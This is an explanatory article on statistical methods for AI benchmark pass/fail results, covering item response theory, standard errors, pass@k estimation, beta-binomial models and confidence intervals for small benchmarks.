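# Statistical models of pass-or-fail results in AI capability evaluation

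## How a pass or fail is turned into a probability

In most tests of artificial intelligence, an AI system attempts a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or errands on a computer, and a grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark. People draw broader conclusions from these marks, for instance that one system is more capable than another, or that a system can do a certain kind of work. Those conclusions depend on a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how a system's ability and a task's difficulty combine to produce a pass. The simplest summary of the marks is the percentage of tasks passed. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists and educational testers developed for examinations, estimates both the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question from the same table of results.

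The test-taker in AI evaluation is often more than a language model. It may also include tools and a scaffold, the program that passes the task to the language model and executes the actions it outputs. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, the scaffold contributes substantially to performance, so an ability estimated for the combination partly reflects the scaffold. Here, "system" means the whole combination, and "model" on its own means the statistical model.

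### An attempt as a Bernoulli trial

Models of pass-or-fail results treat each attempt at a task as a Bernoulli trial, which is a random event with exactly two outcomes, such as a coin toss. A given system passes a given task on one attempt with probability p, called the success probability, and fails with probability 1 − p.

Language models usually write by drawing each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The temperature setting controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely candidate, and at temperature 0 a model should in theory repeat itself exactly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, checked this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues graded by automated tests. They ran three language models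 in two scaffolds at two temperature settings each, and put every combination through the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. At temperature 0, the pass rate of Qwen3-32B in one scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. Likely causes include rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. Two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then arrive at different solutions.

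Evaluators report the average success probability over a benchmark's tasks as "pass@1". This average doesn't show how much the probability varies from task to task, which can be a lot. DeepSWE-preview, a language model trained specifically for coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4% in the scaffold it was trained with. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance, the system would have passed 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% all five times. If every task had instead been certain to pass or certain to fail, both figures would have been 34.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, between these extremes, because the system was nearly certain to pass some tasks, nearly certain to fail others, and passed or failed many by chance.

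Chance affects results less on shorter problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 language models solve 99 recent programming puzzles five times each, at a low temperature. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the puzzles. Their analysis gives each puzzle its own success probability and assumes the five runs are independent draws from it. That assumption would fail if a provider cached answers or its servers changed behavior over the days of the experiment, and Zhou and colleagues had nothing in place to detect either.

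Nobody can observe p for human test-takers, because a person who sees the same question twice remembers it, so each person contributes only one pass or fail per question. An AI system that keeps no memory between attempts can repeat the same task as often as the evaluator will pay for. The share of passes then estimates p directly, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, treats this as the main way AI measurement can improve on human testing. In practice, most evaluators still run each task once, so they have to estimate p with a statistical model instead.

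### Why raw percentages mislead

All of these models use a response matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per task. Each cell holds 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and is empty if the system never attempted the task. Empty cells are common and rarely random. For example, the matrix for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems from programming contests, covers 72 systems and 1,055 problems, and 88.8% of its cells are filled. Older systems attempted 713 or 880 of the problems, and newer ones attempted all 1,055. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, newer systems also tend to be more capable, so the pattern of empty cells itself carries information about capability.

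A made-up matrix is enough to show the trouble.

| System | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 67% |
| Newer | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Reference A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Reference B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Older scored 67% and Newer 33% only because Older took the three easier tasks and Newer took the other three. The two reference systems took all six tasks, and each passed two of the first three and one of the last three, the same results Older and Newer got on their own halves. Nothing in the table favors any of the four systems over another.

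Classical test theory, the older approach in psychological testing, works with total scores. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a statistical review of the field, describes total scores as suitable when everyone answers the same questions, but as less powerful or even unusable when they do not. Item response theory (IRT) instead starts from each test-taker's result on each question.

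### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each system one number (its ability) and each task one number (its difficulty), and lets only the difference between them matter:

P(pass) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It is close to 0 for large negative x, exactly one half at x = 0, and close to 1 for large positive x. If x is the system's ability minus the task's difficulty, a system of ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Its expected score is therefore 73% on a benchmark of difficulty-0 tasks and 27% on a benchmark of difficulty-2 tasks, although its ability is the same on both.

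The formula is easier to handle in odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Under the Rasch model the odds are e^(ability − difficulty), so a system that gains one unit of ability multiplies its odds by about 2.72 on every task. The effect on the probability depends on how difficult the task is relative to the system's ability. Going from ability 1 to ability 2 raises the success probability from 50% to 73% on a task of difficulty 1, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% on a task of difficulty −3. Dividing one system's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in ability. An evaluator can therefore compare systems tested on different tasks, provided other systems' results link the two sets of tasks.

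When fitted to the small matrix, the Rasch model gives all four systems the same ability. It places the difficulty of T1 to T3 at 0.69 below that ability, which gives each system a two-thirds chance of passing each task, and that of T4 to T6 at 0.69 above it, which gives a one-third chance. If Newer had passed one more of its tasks, it would have tied with Older at 67%, but the model would still have given it the highest ability of the four.

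If every system took every task, percentages rank the systems in the same order as the Rasch model, because under that model a system's total number of passes contains all the information about ability in its results. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic. Among models where only the difference between ability and difficulty counts, the logistic form is the only one with this property. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that a community that reports average scores as its main result is already assuming the Rasch model, whether or not anyone has checked that it fits.

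### Slopes, floors and ceilings

The Rasch model draws the same S-curve for every task and merely shifts it left or right. Real tasks differ in more than that. A clean programming problem with thorough tests may separate systems sharply, while success on a vaguely worded one may depend only loosely on skill. The two-parameter model gives each task a slope as well, which psychometricians call its discrimination:

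P(pass) = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

With a slope of 2, the system with ability 1 has an 88% chance of passing a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. With a slope of 0.5, the chances are closer, at 62% and 38%.

When two tasks have different slopes, which one is harder depends on the system's ability. A system of ability −1 has a 38% chance of passing a shallow task with difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, but only a 5% chance of passing a steep task with difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. At ability 2, the chances are 73% and 95%, so the steep task is easier. The total number of passes is also no longer sufficient for estimating ability, because a pass on a steep task counts for more than a pass on a shallow one. Two systems that pass the same percentage of the same tasks can therefore get different ability estimates.

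Multiple-choice questions raise another difficulty. A system that knows nothing still passes a four-option question about a quarter of the time, whereas both formulas so far push its success probability toward zero. The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing:

P(pass) = floor + (1 − floor) × logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

With a floor, the success probability is halfway between the floor and 100% when ability equals difficulty. For a floor of 25%, that is 62.5%.

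The four-parameter model adds a ceiling below 100%, for tasks that even an excellent system sometimes fails:

P(pass) = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A ceiling on the probability of a pass was originally introduced to account for able students who slip on easy questions. In AI benchmarks, it can also account for a defective task, such as one with a wrong answer key. The IRT software package py-irt (Lalor and Rodriguez, 2022) includes a variant with a ceiling but no floor, which Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2021 for unanswerable questions.

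For the same system of ability 1, the four models give the following chances of success.

| Model | Settings | At difficulty 0 | At difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | none | 73% | 27% |
| Two-parameter | slope 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Three-parameter | slope 2, floor 25% | 91% | 34% |
| Four-parameter | slope 2, floor 25%, ceiling 90% | 82% | 33% |

Adding parameters to a model always allows a closer fit, but the extra parameters take more data to estimate. The textbook's matrix for SWE-bench Verified has 134 systems and 500 tasks, or 67,000 cells. A Rasch model of it has 634 numbers to estimate, a two-parameter model 1,134, and a four-parameter model 2,134, and many of the extra ones describe parts of a curve where there are few systems. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, warn against using the three-parameter model on small and medium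 datasets, because it needed far more data to recover abilities in simulations. *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) introduced the four-parameter model's ceiling, but the ceiling improved the fit on only two of four sets of student test data and generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged. That result may not carry over to AI benchmarks, where broken tasks may be a more common reason for strong systems to fail than carelessness is for strong students.

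### Fitting the model to a response matrix

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties. The evaluator has only the ones and zeros, and looks for the abilities and difficulties that make them least surprising. The measure of surprise is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole matrix. Write P(i, j) for the success probability of system i on task j. Then:

L = the product, over all filled cells, of P(i, j) where the cell holds a pass and 1 − P(i, j) where it holds a fail

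Empty cells drop out of the product, and this is how a single fit can take in systems that faced different tasks.

Suppose a system passes a task of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 2. If its ability is 1, the likelihood of this result is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If its ability is 0 or 2, the likelihood is 0.44. The best estimate is 1. If the system instead fails the easy task and passes the hard one, the likelihoods are much lower (0.07 at ability 1, 0.06 at ability 0 or 2), but the peak is again at 1. The estimate is the same because it depends only on how many of the two tasks the system passes, a property called the sufficiency of the total score. Under the Rasch model, the fitted ability is always the value at which the expected number of passes on the tasks taken equals the actual number. A system with a perfect record therefore has no finite ability estimate, because the expected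 number approaches the total as ability rises but never reaches it. Similarly, a task that every system passes, or every system fails, has no finite difficulty estimate.

Joint maximum likelihood, one of several ways to estimate the values, treats every ability and difficulty as a fixed unknown and adjusts them all together until L stops rising. It is the easiest method to program, but when the number of tasks is fixed, its difficulty estimates stay biased no matter how many systems are added. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, an earlier edition of the textbook, the bias is small once a benchmark has more than about a hundred tasks.

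Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the flaw by treating abilities as random draws from a population, usually one that follows a bell curve. It averages the likelihood over that population, which leaves only the task parameters to estimate, and then estimates each system's ability in a second step. Chen and colleagues regard this as perhaps the firmer basis for statistical inference. That seems right for students, but the bell curve is more of a convenience for the systems on an AI leaderboard, because they are hardly a random sample.

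The other two methods are Bayesian. They combine a prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing any data, with the likelihood to produce a posterior distribution over all the unknowns. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long series of random steps through the posterior, visiting each region in proportion to its probability, and the spread of the visited values shows how uncertain each estimate is. It is slow, but accurate if it runs long enough. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler shape, typically one bell curve per parameter, adjusted to match as closely as possible. Wu and colleagues report speedups of up to 200 times from their version, and Lalor and Rodriguez used py-irt on a graphics processor to fit a Rasch model to more than 100,000 tasks and 100 systems in under a minute. A prior also solves the perfect-record problem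 by keeping estimates finite. None of this establishes how reliable these methods are on a few dozen AI systems.

### What the models assume

All four models assume that one number is enough to describe each system's ability. Under the Rasch model, the system with the higher ability must have the better chance of success on every task, so the model cannot represent a system that is better than another at mathematics but worse at coding. AI evaluators can check this assumption directly by running several systems repeatedly on several tasks, estimating each system's probability of success on each task, and seeing whether the order of the systems stays the same across tasks, allowing for sampling error.

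The product in the likelihood also depends on what psychometricians call local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are given, the outcome on one task provides no further information about the outcome on another. This is separate from the independence of repeated attempts at a single task. Outcomes can still be correlated across the matrix because strong systems pass most tasks and weak ones pass few, and the model accounts for this through ability. The assumption fails when tasks are connected in some other way, such as when several questions concern one reading passage and a system that misreads the passage fails them all. Stanford AIMS Lab lists shared prompt templates and dataset splits as other possible causes, and proposes looking for pairs of tasks whose results remain correlated after the model has accounted for ability. When a violation goes unnoticed, ten connected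 tasks count as ten separate pieces of evidence though they may be worth only two or three, and the fit looks more certain than it is.

The likelihood is also a product across systems, so it treats the systems as independent of one another. Chen and colleagues state this assumption for people, and it is reasonable for people sitting an exam in separate seats. But many AI systems are successive versions of one product, or the same language model in different scaffolds, and these may well share specific weaknesses that have little to do with general ability.

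The probability of success should also rise with ability, which in the formulas means a slope above zero. The two-parameter model does not force fitted slopes to be positive, and a negative one is usually a reason to check the task. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an example from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. The question with the most negative slope asked why demand for rentals had decreased, but the answer key's answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. Better systems did worse on this question, which they attribute to an annotation error. The negative slope made it possible to find the error without reading the question first.

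### The zero and the unit are conventions

An ability of 0 does not mean no ability. Add 5 to every ability and 5 to every difficulty, and each difference stays as it was:

(ability + 5) − (difficulty + 5) = ability − difficulty

Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The likelihood is therefore unchanged too, and no amount of data can be used to tell the two versions apart. Whoever fits the model has to choose where to put zero, commonly by making the abilities average zero, making the difficulties average zero, or fixing the difficulty of one task as an anchor.

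The unit of the scale is also arbitrary in the models with slopes, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Researchers usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of abilities in the reference group to 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the group that supplied the data, which is the reading Zhuang and colleagues recommend. The Rasch model instead fixes the slope at 1, so one unit of ability always multiplies the odds by 2.72. This choice is arbitrary too, since a common slope of 2 or 0.1 would describe the same data equally well if abilities and difficulties were rescaled to match.

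For this reason, "twice as able" has no meaning on such a scale, and an ability of 1.6 from one fit can't be compared with a 1.6 from another unless shared tasks or systems link the two fits. Differences within one fit are meaningful because they determine the odds, but equal differences may not represent equal gains in capability.

### From examinations to machine learning

IRT grew out of the problem shown in the small matrix above, that scores depend on the questions. In *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, a report for the Educational Testing Service in the United States, Lord (1951) observed that the peculiarities of a test's questions can sharply affect the distribution of its scores, and built a theory relating scores to the underlying trait. Rasch published his model in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum's two- and three-parameter logistic models appeared in 1968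 in a textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. Large international school assessments such as PISA still use models of this family. Machine-learning researchers began using these models around 2016, with early papers by Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues and by John Lalor and colleagues. In his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*, José Hernández-Orallo argued more broadly for describing AI systems by their abilities instead of their scores on particular tasks.

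IRT needs answers from many test-takers, and human answers are expensive, but early on it was not obvious that machines could be used instead. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained 1,000 small neural networks on each of two language tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether a film review is positive. They varied the amount of training data and deliberately corrupted some of the labels so that the networks would range from poor to good. They then fitted one Rasch model to the networks' answers and another to the answers of 1,000 people on the same questions. Each fit had its own zero and unit, so they compared the rankings of the difficulties rather than their values. The rank correlation between machine and human difficulty was 0.41 for the sentence task and 0.33 for the reviews, rising to 0.50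 and 0.39 with a more elaborate network. Between two halves of the human crowd it was 0.99. The method worked on machines, but a question that was hard for people was only somewhat likely to be hard for the networks.

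## Estimating a success rate from one benchmark

Item response models use results from many systems, but an evaluator often has only one system and one benchmark. The only estimate available is then the percentage of tasks passed. How informative that percentage is depends on the number of tasks, where they came from, and how widely the system's success probability varies among them.

### The standard error of a score

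Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 80. A single attempt with success probability p, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). If the n attempts are independent, their variances add up to n × p(1 − p). Turning the total into an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of that:

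standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. Because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the measured score. For 80 passes in 100 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so the usual 95% interval runs from 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

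Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool of similar tasks and defines the "true" score as the system's average success probability over that pool. The 4 points then describe how much the score would move if the benchmark's makers drew another 100 tasks in the same way. If the tasks are bug fixes from a dozen Python projects, the interval applies only to similar bug fixes in similar projects, and any claim about software engineering in general needs a separate argument. Even that narrow reading overstates what the interval supports, because benchmark makers rarely draw tasks at random. They throw out tasks that are ambiguous or hard to grade, and some keep only tasks that current systems fail.

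Sometimes the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks, for example when checking whether an update has broken anything. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, and the only error left comes from random variation in the attempts.

### Differences between tasks and luck within a task

Write m for the average success probability over the pool and p for the probability on a particular task. The variance of a single result splits into two parts:

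m(1 − m) = variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p) over tasks

The variance of p across tasks reflects which tasks happened to be in the benchmark, and the average of p(1 − p) reflects luck in the attempts.

Two hypothetical benchmarks show the extremes. On benchmark A, the system always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. On benchmark B, it has a 50% chance of passing each task. Its expected score is 50% on both, and a random sample of 100 tasks, each attempted once, gives a standard error of 5 percentage points in either case. If the evaluator reruns the same 100 tasks, the score on A will be the same, because all of its variance comes from differences between tasks. The score on B will vary with a standard error of 5 points again, because all of its variance comes from chance on each attempt.

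Repeated attempts reduce only the luck. With K attempts at each of n tasks:

standard error = √((variance of p + average of p(1 − p)/K)/n)

Ten attempts per task cut the standard error on B from 5 points to 1.6 but don't change it on A. Miller works through a case in between, here called benchmark C, where the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and luck on individual attempts contributes twice as much, 1/6. Two attempts per task remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, six remove five ninths, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. With 100 tasks, the standard error on C falls from 5.0 points to 4.1 with two attempts and 3.3 with six, and never goes below 2.9.

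For the same number of attempts, running new tasks reduces the error more than repeating old ones. On C, 200 attempts give an error of 4.1 points if the evaluator runs 100 tasks twice, and 3.5 points if the evaluator runs 200 tasks once. Repeating tasks makes sense when the benchmark has no more of them, or when the evaluator wants to know more than the average.

Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks are also not 1,000 independent results. Entering n = 1,000 into the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points for all three benchmarks, which is right only for B. The safe procedure is to average the attempts at each task, then compute the standard error from the spread of the 100 averages.

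Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of luck. Suppose a language model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its success probabilities are spread as on C. At temperature 0, the model in principle always gives its more likely answer, so every success probability rounds to 0 or 1, as on A. The error from a single run is as large as before, and more attempts no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the probabilities had run from one third to 1, it would go from 67% to 75%.

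The balance between the two kinds of variance changes when an evaluator compares two systems on the same tasks. Subtracting one system's result from the other's on each task cancels their shared difficulty, but not the luck in their attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared every pair of models this way and found that luck in the attempts typically outweighed the remaining differences between tasks. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to help more when comparing two systems than when estimating one system's score.

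### Passing once and passing every time

Some uses of AI need only one success. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can let a system try ten times and keep whichever program passes. Other uses, such as processing invoices unattended, need a success every time. For a single task with success probability p and k independent attempts:

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of passing every time = p^k

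Evaluators call the average of the first quantity over a benchmark "pass@k" and the average of the second "pass^k". Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the second name in 2024, and it is easy to misread. The three benchmarks have the same average score but differ greatly on these measures.

| Benchmark (100 tasks) | Standard error, one attempt each | Standard error, ten attempts each | At least one pass in ten | Ten passes in ten |
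|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half of tasks at 100%, half at 0% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 50% | 50% |
| C: evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| B: every task at 50% | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A single run can't distinguish these benchmarks, since each gives about 50 passes and 50 failures. Two attempts per task are enough in principle, because the system passes both attempts on 50% of tasks in A, 25% in B and 33% in C.

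The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who introduced the code-writing language model Codex and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The obvious method is to measure the share of passes and put it in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. That estimate comes out too low on average. If the true p is 20%, for instance, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 67%, but an evaluator who makes five attempts and uses the obvious method will get 52% on average. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c passes, and asked what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain at least one pass:

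pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. On average, this estimate equals the true value whenever n is at least k. The same counting gives C(c, k)/C(n, k) as the estimated chance that all k attempts pass. With five passes in six attempts, the single-try rate is 83%. The pass@4 estimate is 100% because any four of the six attempts include a pass, and the pass^4 estimate is 33% because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four avoid the failure.

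Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts. As with DeepSWE-preview, the success probabilities varied widely from task to task. Three of the problems that Chen and colleagues printed had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A problem with a success probability of 0.005 has only a 39% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognize the successful attempt. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of the problems when one of 100 attempts was selected using the benchmark's own tests. It solved 44.5% when the selected program was the one with the highest average probability per token, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. The best temperature also depended on k. For a smaller Codex model, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, since a higher temperature produces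 more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. Pass@1 and pass@100 for the same model may therefore have been measured at different temperatures.

### The beta-binomial model

The unbiased estimator cannot go beyond the number of attempts made. To estimate results for 1,000 attempts after making 20, an evaluator has to assume something about how success probabilities are distributed over tasks. The beta-binomial model assumes that each task's p is a random draw from a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the distribution's average is α/(α + β). When α and β are both 1, the curve is flat, as on benchmark C. When both are large, nearly all tasks have about the same probability, as on B. When both are close to 0, most tasks have probabilities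 near 0 or 1, as on A.

Given p, the number of passes in b attempts follows the ordinary binomial distribution. Averaging over the beta curve gives the probability of seeing s passes on a task:

P(s passes in b attempts) = C(b, s) × Be(s + α, b − s + β)/Be(α, β)

Be is the beta function, a standard integral that software can compute. Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the counts on all tasks together most likely. With five attempts per task, a flat curve makes every count from 0 to 5 equally common, at one task in six. The share of tasks with no passes would be only about 3% on B and half on A. Having many tasks at 0 and many at 5 therefore lowers the fitted α and β. With a single attempt per task, the counts determine only the average, so the spread cannot be estimated.

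Once α and β are in hand, the predicted share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is a simple product:

unsolved after k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For the flat curve, the product is 1/(k + 1). The unsolved share after ten attempts is therefore 1/11, which gives the 90.9% for benchmark C in the table. This model describes the spread of one system's results on one pool of tasks. Unlike the Rasch model, it does not give each task a difficulty that carries over to other systems. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) instead put probabilities from an item response model into the pass@k formula.

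### How spread produces power laws

Researchers who let language models attempt problems thousands of times found that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly like k^(−b) for some constant b, a pattern known as a power law. (Strictly, the power law describes minus the logarithm of the average pass@k, which nearly equals the unsolved share once most problems have been solved.) This is odd because, on a single problem with probability p of success per attempt, the chance of no success in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and so much faster.

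Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the spread of p. They looked at 128 mathematics problems attempted by small language models, and at 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried repeatedly to get AI systems to answer. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially. In the average, however, the easy problems soon stop contributing, and at large k the remaining failures come from a shrinking group of problems with tiny success probabilities. If the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like p^(b−1), there are enough of these problems for the average to follow a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. For a beta distribution, the exponent is α.

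In the flat case, where α = 1, the unsolved share is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. With α = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only about threefold. On benchmark B, the unsolved share is 0.1% after 10 attempts and less than one in 10^30 after 100. The explanation also covers Llama 3 8B, an exception in the data. This model complied with every harmful request within the budget of attempts, so it had no group of near-zero probabilities, and its average fell faster than any power law.

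The theorem describes a smooth distribution, but a real benchmark has a finite list of tasks. If the system can never solve some of them, the curve flattens at that share, as it does at 50% on A. If it can solve all of them, the hardest task eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the decline becomes exponential. A power law seen between 10 and 10,000 attempts may therefore not hold up to 10 million.

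To predict pass@k at larger k, researchers commonly computed it at every k up to the number of attempts made and fitted a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that the points are not independent because they come from the same attempts, that they differ in precision, and that the power law may not yet hold at small k. The lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also criticize the fitting method used by Schaeffer and colleagues (several people worked on both papers), because it sorted the measured success rates into bins and underestimated pass@k. In one test, they allowed each method 10,000 attempts in total across a dataset and checked its predictions against 10,000 attempts at each problem. The most accurate method fitted a beta-binomial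 model directly to the counts and gave the extra attempts to the problems with the fewest successes so far.

The beta fit still assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed, which rules out systems that learn from their earlier failures. As attempts accumulate, the fit settles on the best-fitting beta distribution. If the real distribution has another shape, the predictions can stay wrong even with more data.

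### Tasks that share a source

Results are related when they come from several attempts at one task, or from several tasks built from one source, such as questions about the same reading passage. The simple standard error treats these results as independent, as does the likelihood of an item response model. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that groups related questions into clusters and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is positive when both results are above average or both are below, so the standard error grows when results within a cluster tend to agree. If the results within each cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

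On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the benchmark is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the ratio varies this much, the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

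Survey statisticians plan for grouped samples with a formula that also applies to tasks. If tasks come in groups of size g, and a share ρ of the variance lies between groups, the variance of the average is 1 + (g − 1)ρ times what independent tasks would give. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this formula with a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each of its template questions in school mathematics. With ρ at 0.74 and groups of ten, the variance is 7.7 times as large by this formula, so 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. In repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The variance rose by more than the formula implies because 100 templates were a large share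 of all those available. Correcting for this brought the prediction into line with the results.

Results on other benchmarks cluster far less. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, the typical ρ was about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from just two repositories raised the standard deviation of the estimated success rate from 7.1 to 9.0 percentage points.

Many evaluators get their error bars from a bootstrap instead of a formula. They redraw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, recompute the score each time, and take the middle 95% of a few thousand results. A clustered bootstrap redraws whole clusters instead of single tasks. The evaluation organization METR uses a layered version to estimate how long a task AI systems can complete. The method needs enough clusters to redraw. In Qiu's experiments with 10 templates, a nominal 95% interval from the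 clustered bootstrap contained the true score 85% of the time, and the simple interval only 51%. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, the clustered bootstrap interval never contained the true score, because every redraw returned the same repository. To correct for this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other tasks or systems and uses it to widen the simple interval. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-try scores, but coverage was still too low for pass@16.

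### Small benchmarks and zero passes

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are now too small for this approximation. The problem is clearest when a score is 0% or 100%. If a system fails all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

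A system that sometimes succeeds can easily fail 20 times in a row. If its success probability is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20, which drops to 5% when p is 13.9%. Zero passes in 20 attempts are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A system with that rate would have a 78% chance of passing at least once in ten more attempts. When the number of attempts, n, is larger, the upper bound is close to 3/n, so it takes about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%.

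The meaning of the 14% bound depends on how the 20 attempts were divided among tasks. If they were all at one task, it is a bound on the chance of passing that task. If they were single attempts at 20 different tasks, it is a bound on the average chance over the pool, and the system might always pass one task in seven and never pass the rest. If they were five attempts at each of four tasks, and the system's result on a task never changes, there are only four pieces of evidence and the bound is 53%.

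To see how intervals behave away from the extremes, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer tasks. The ordinary bootstrap also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval performed better. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the measured score would be within 1.96 standard errors of p. It calculates the standard error from p instead of from the measured score, so it does not shrink to zero width when the score is 0%. The Bayesian method starts with all success rates equally plausible and, after s passes and f failures, takes its interval from a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1.

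These simulations favor the Bayesian interval somewhat, because the main ones drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the one based on the central limit theorem. They accept that the theorem is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of tasks, so the disagreement mainly concerns smaller ones. For 80 passes in 100 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%, about one percentage point lower at each end than the interval from the central limit theorem. The alternatives take one line of code, so there is little reason to avoid them, but on a benchmark of this size, overlooking a cluster of related tasks causes a much larger error than using the wrong interval formula.

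### Rephrased questions

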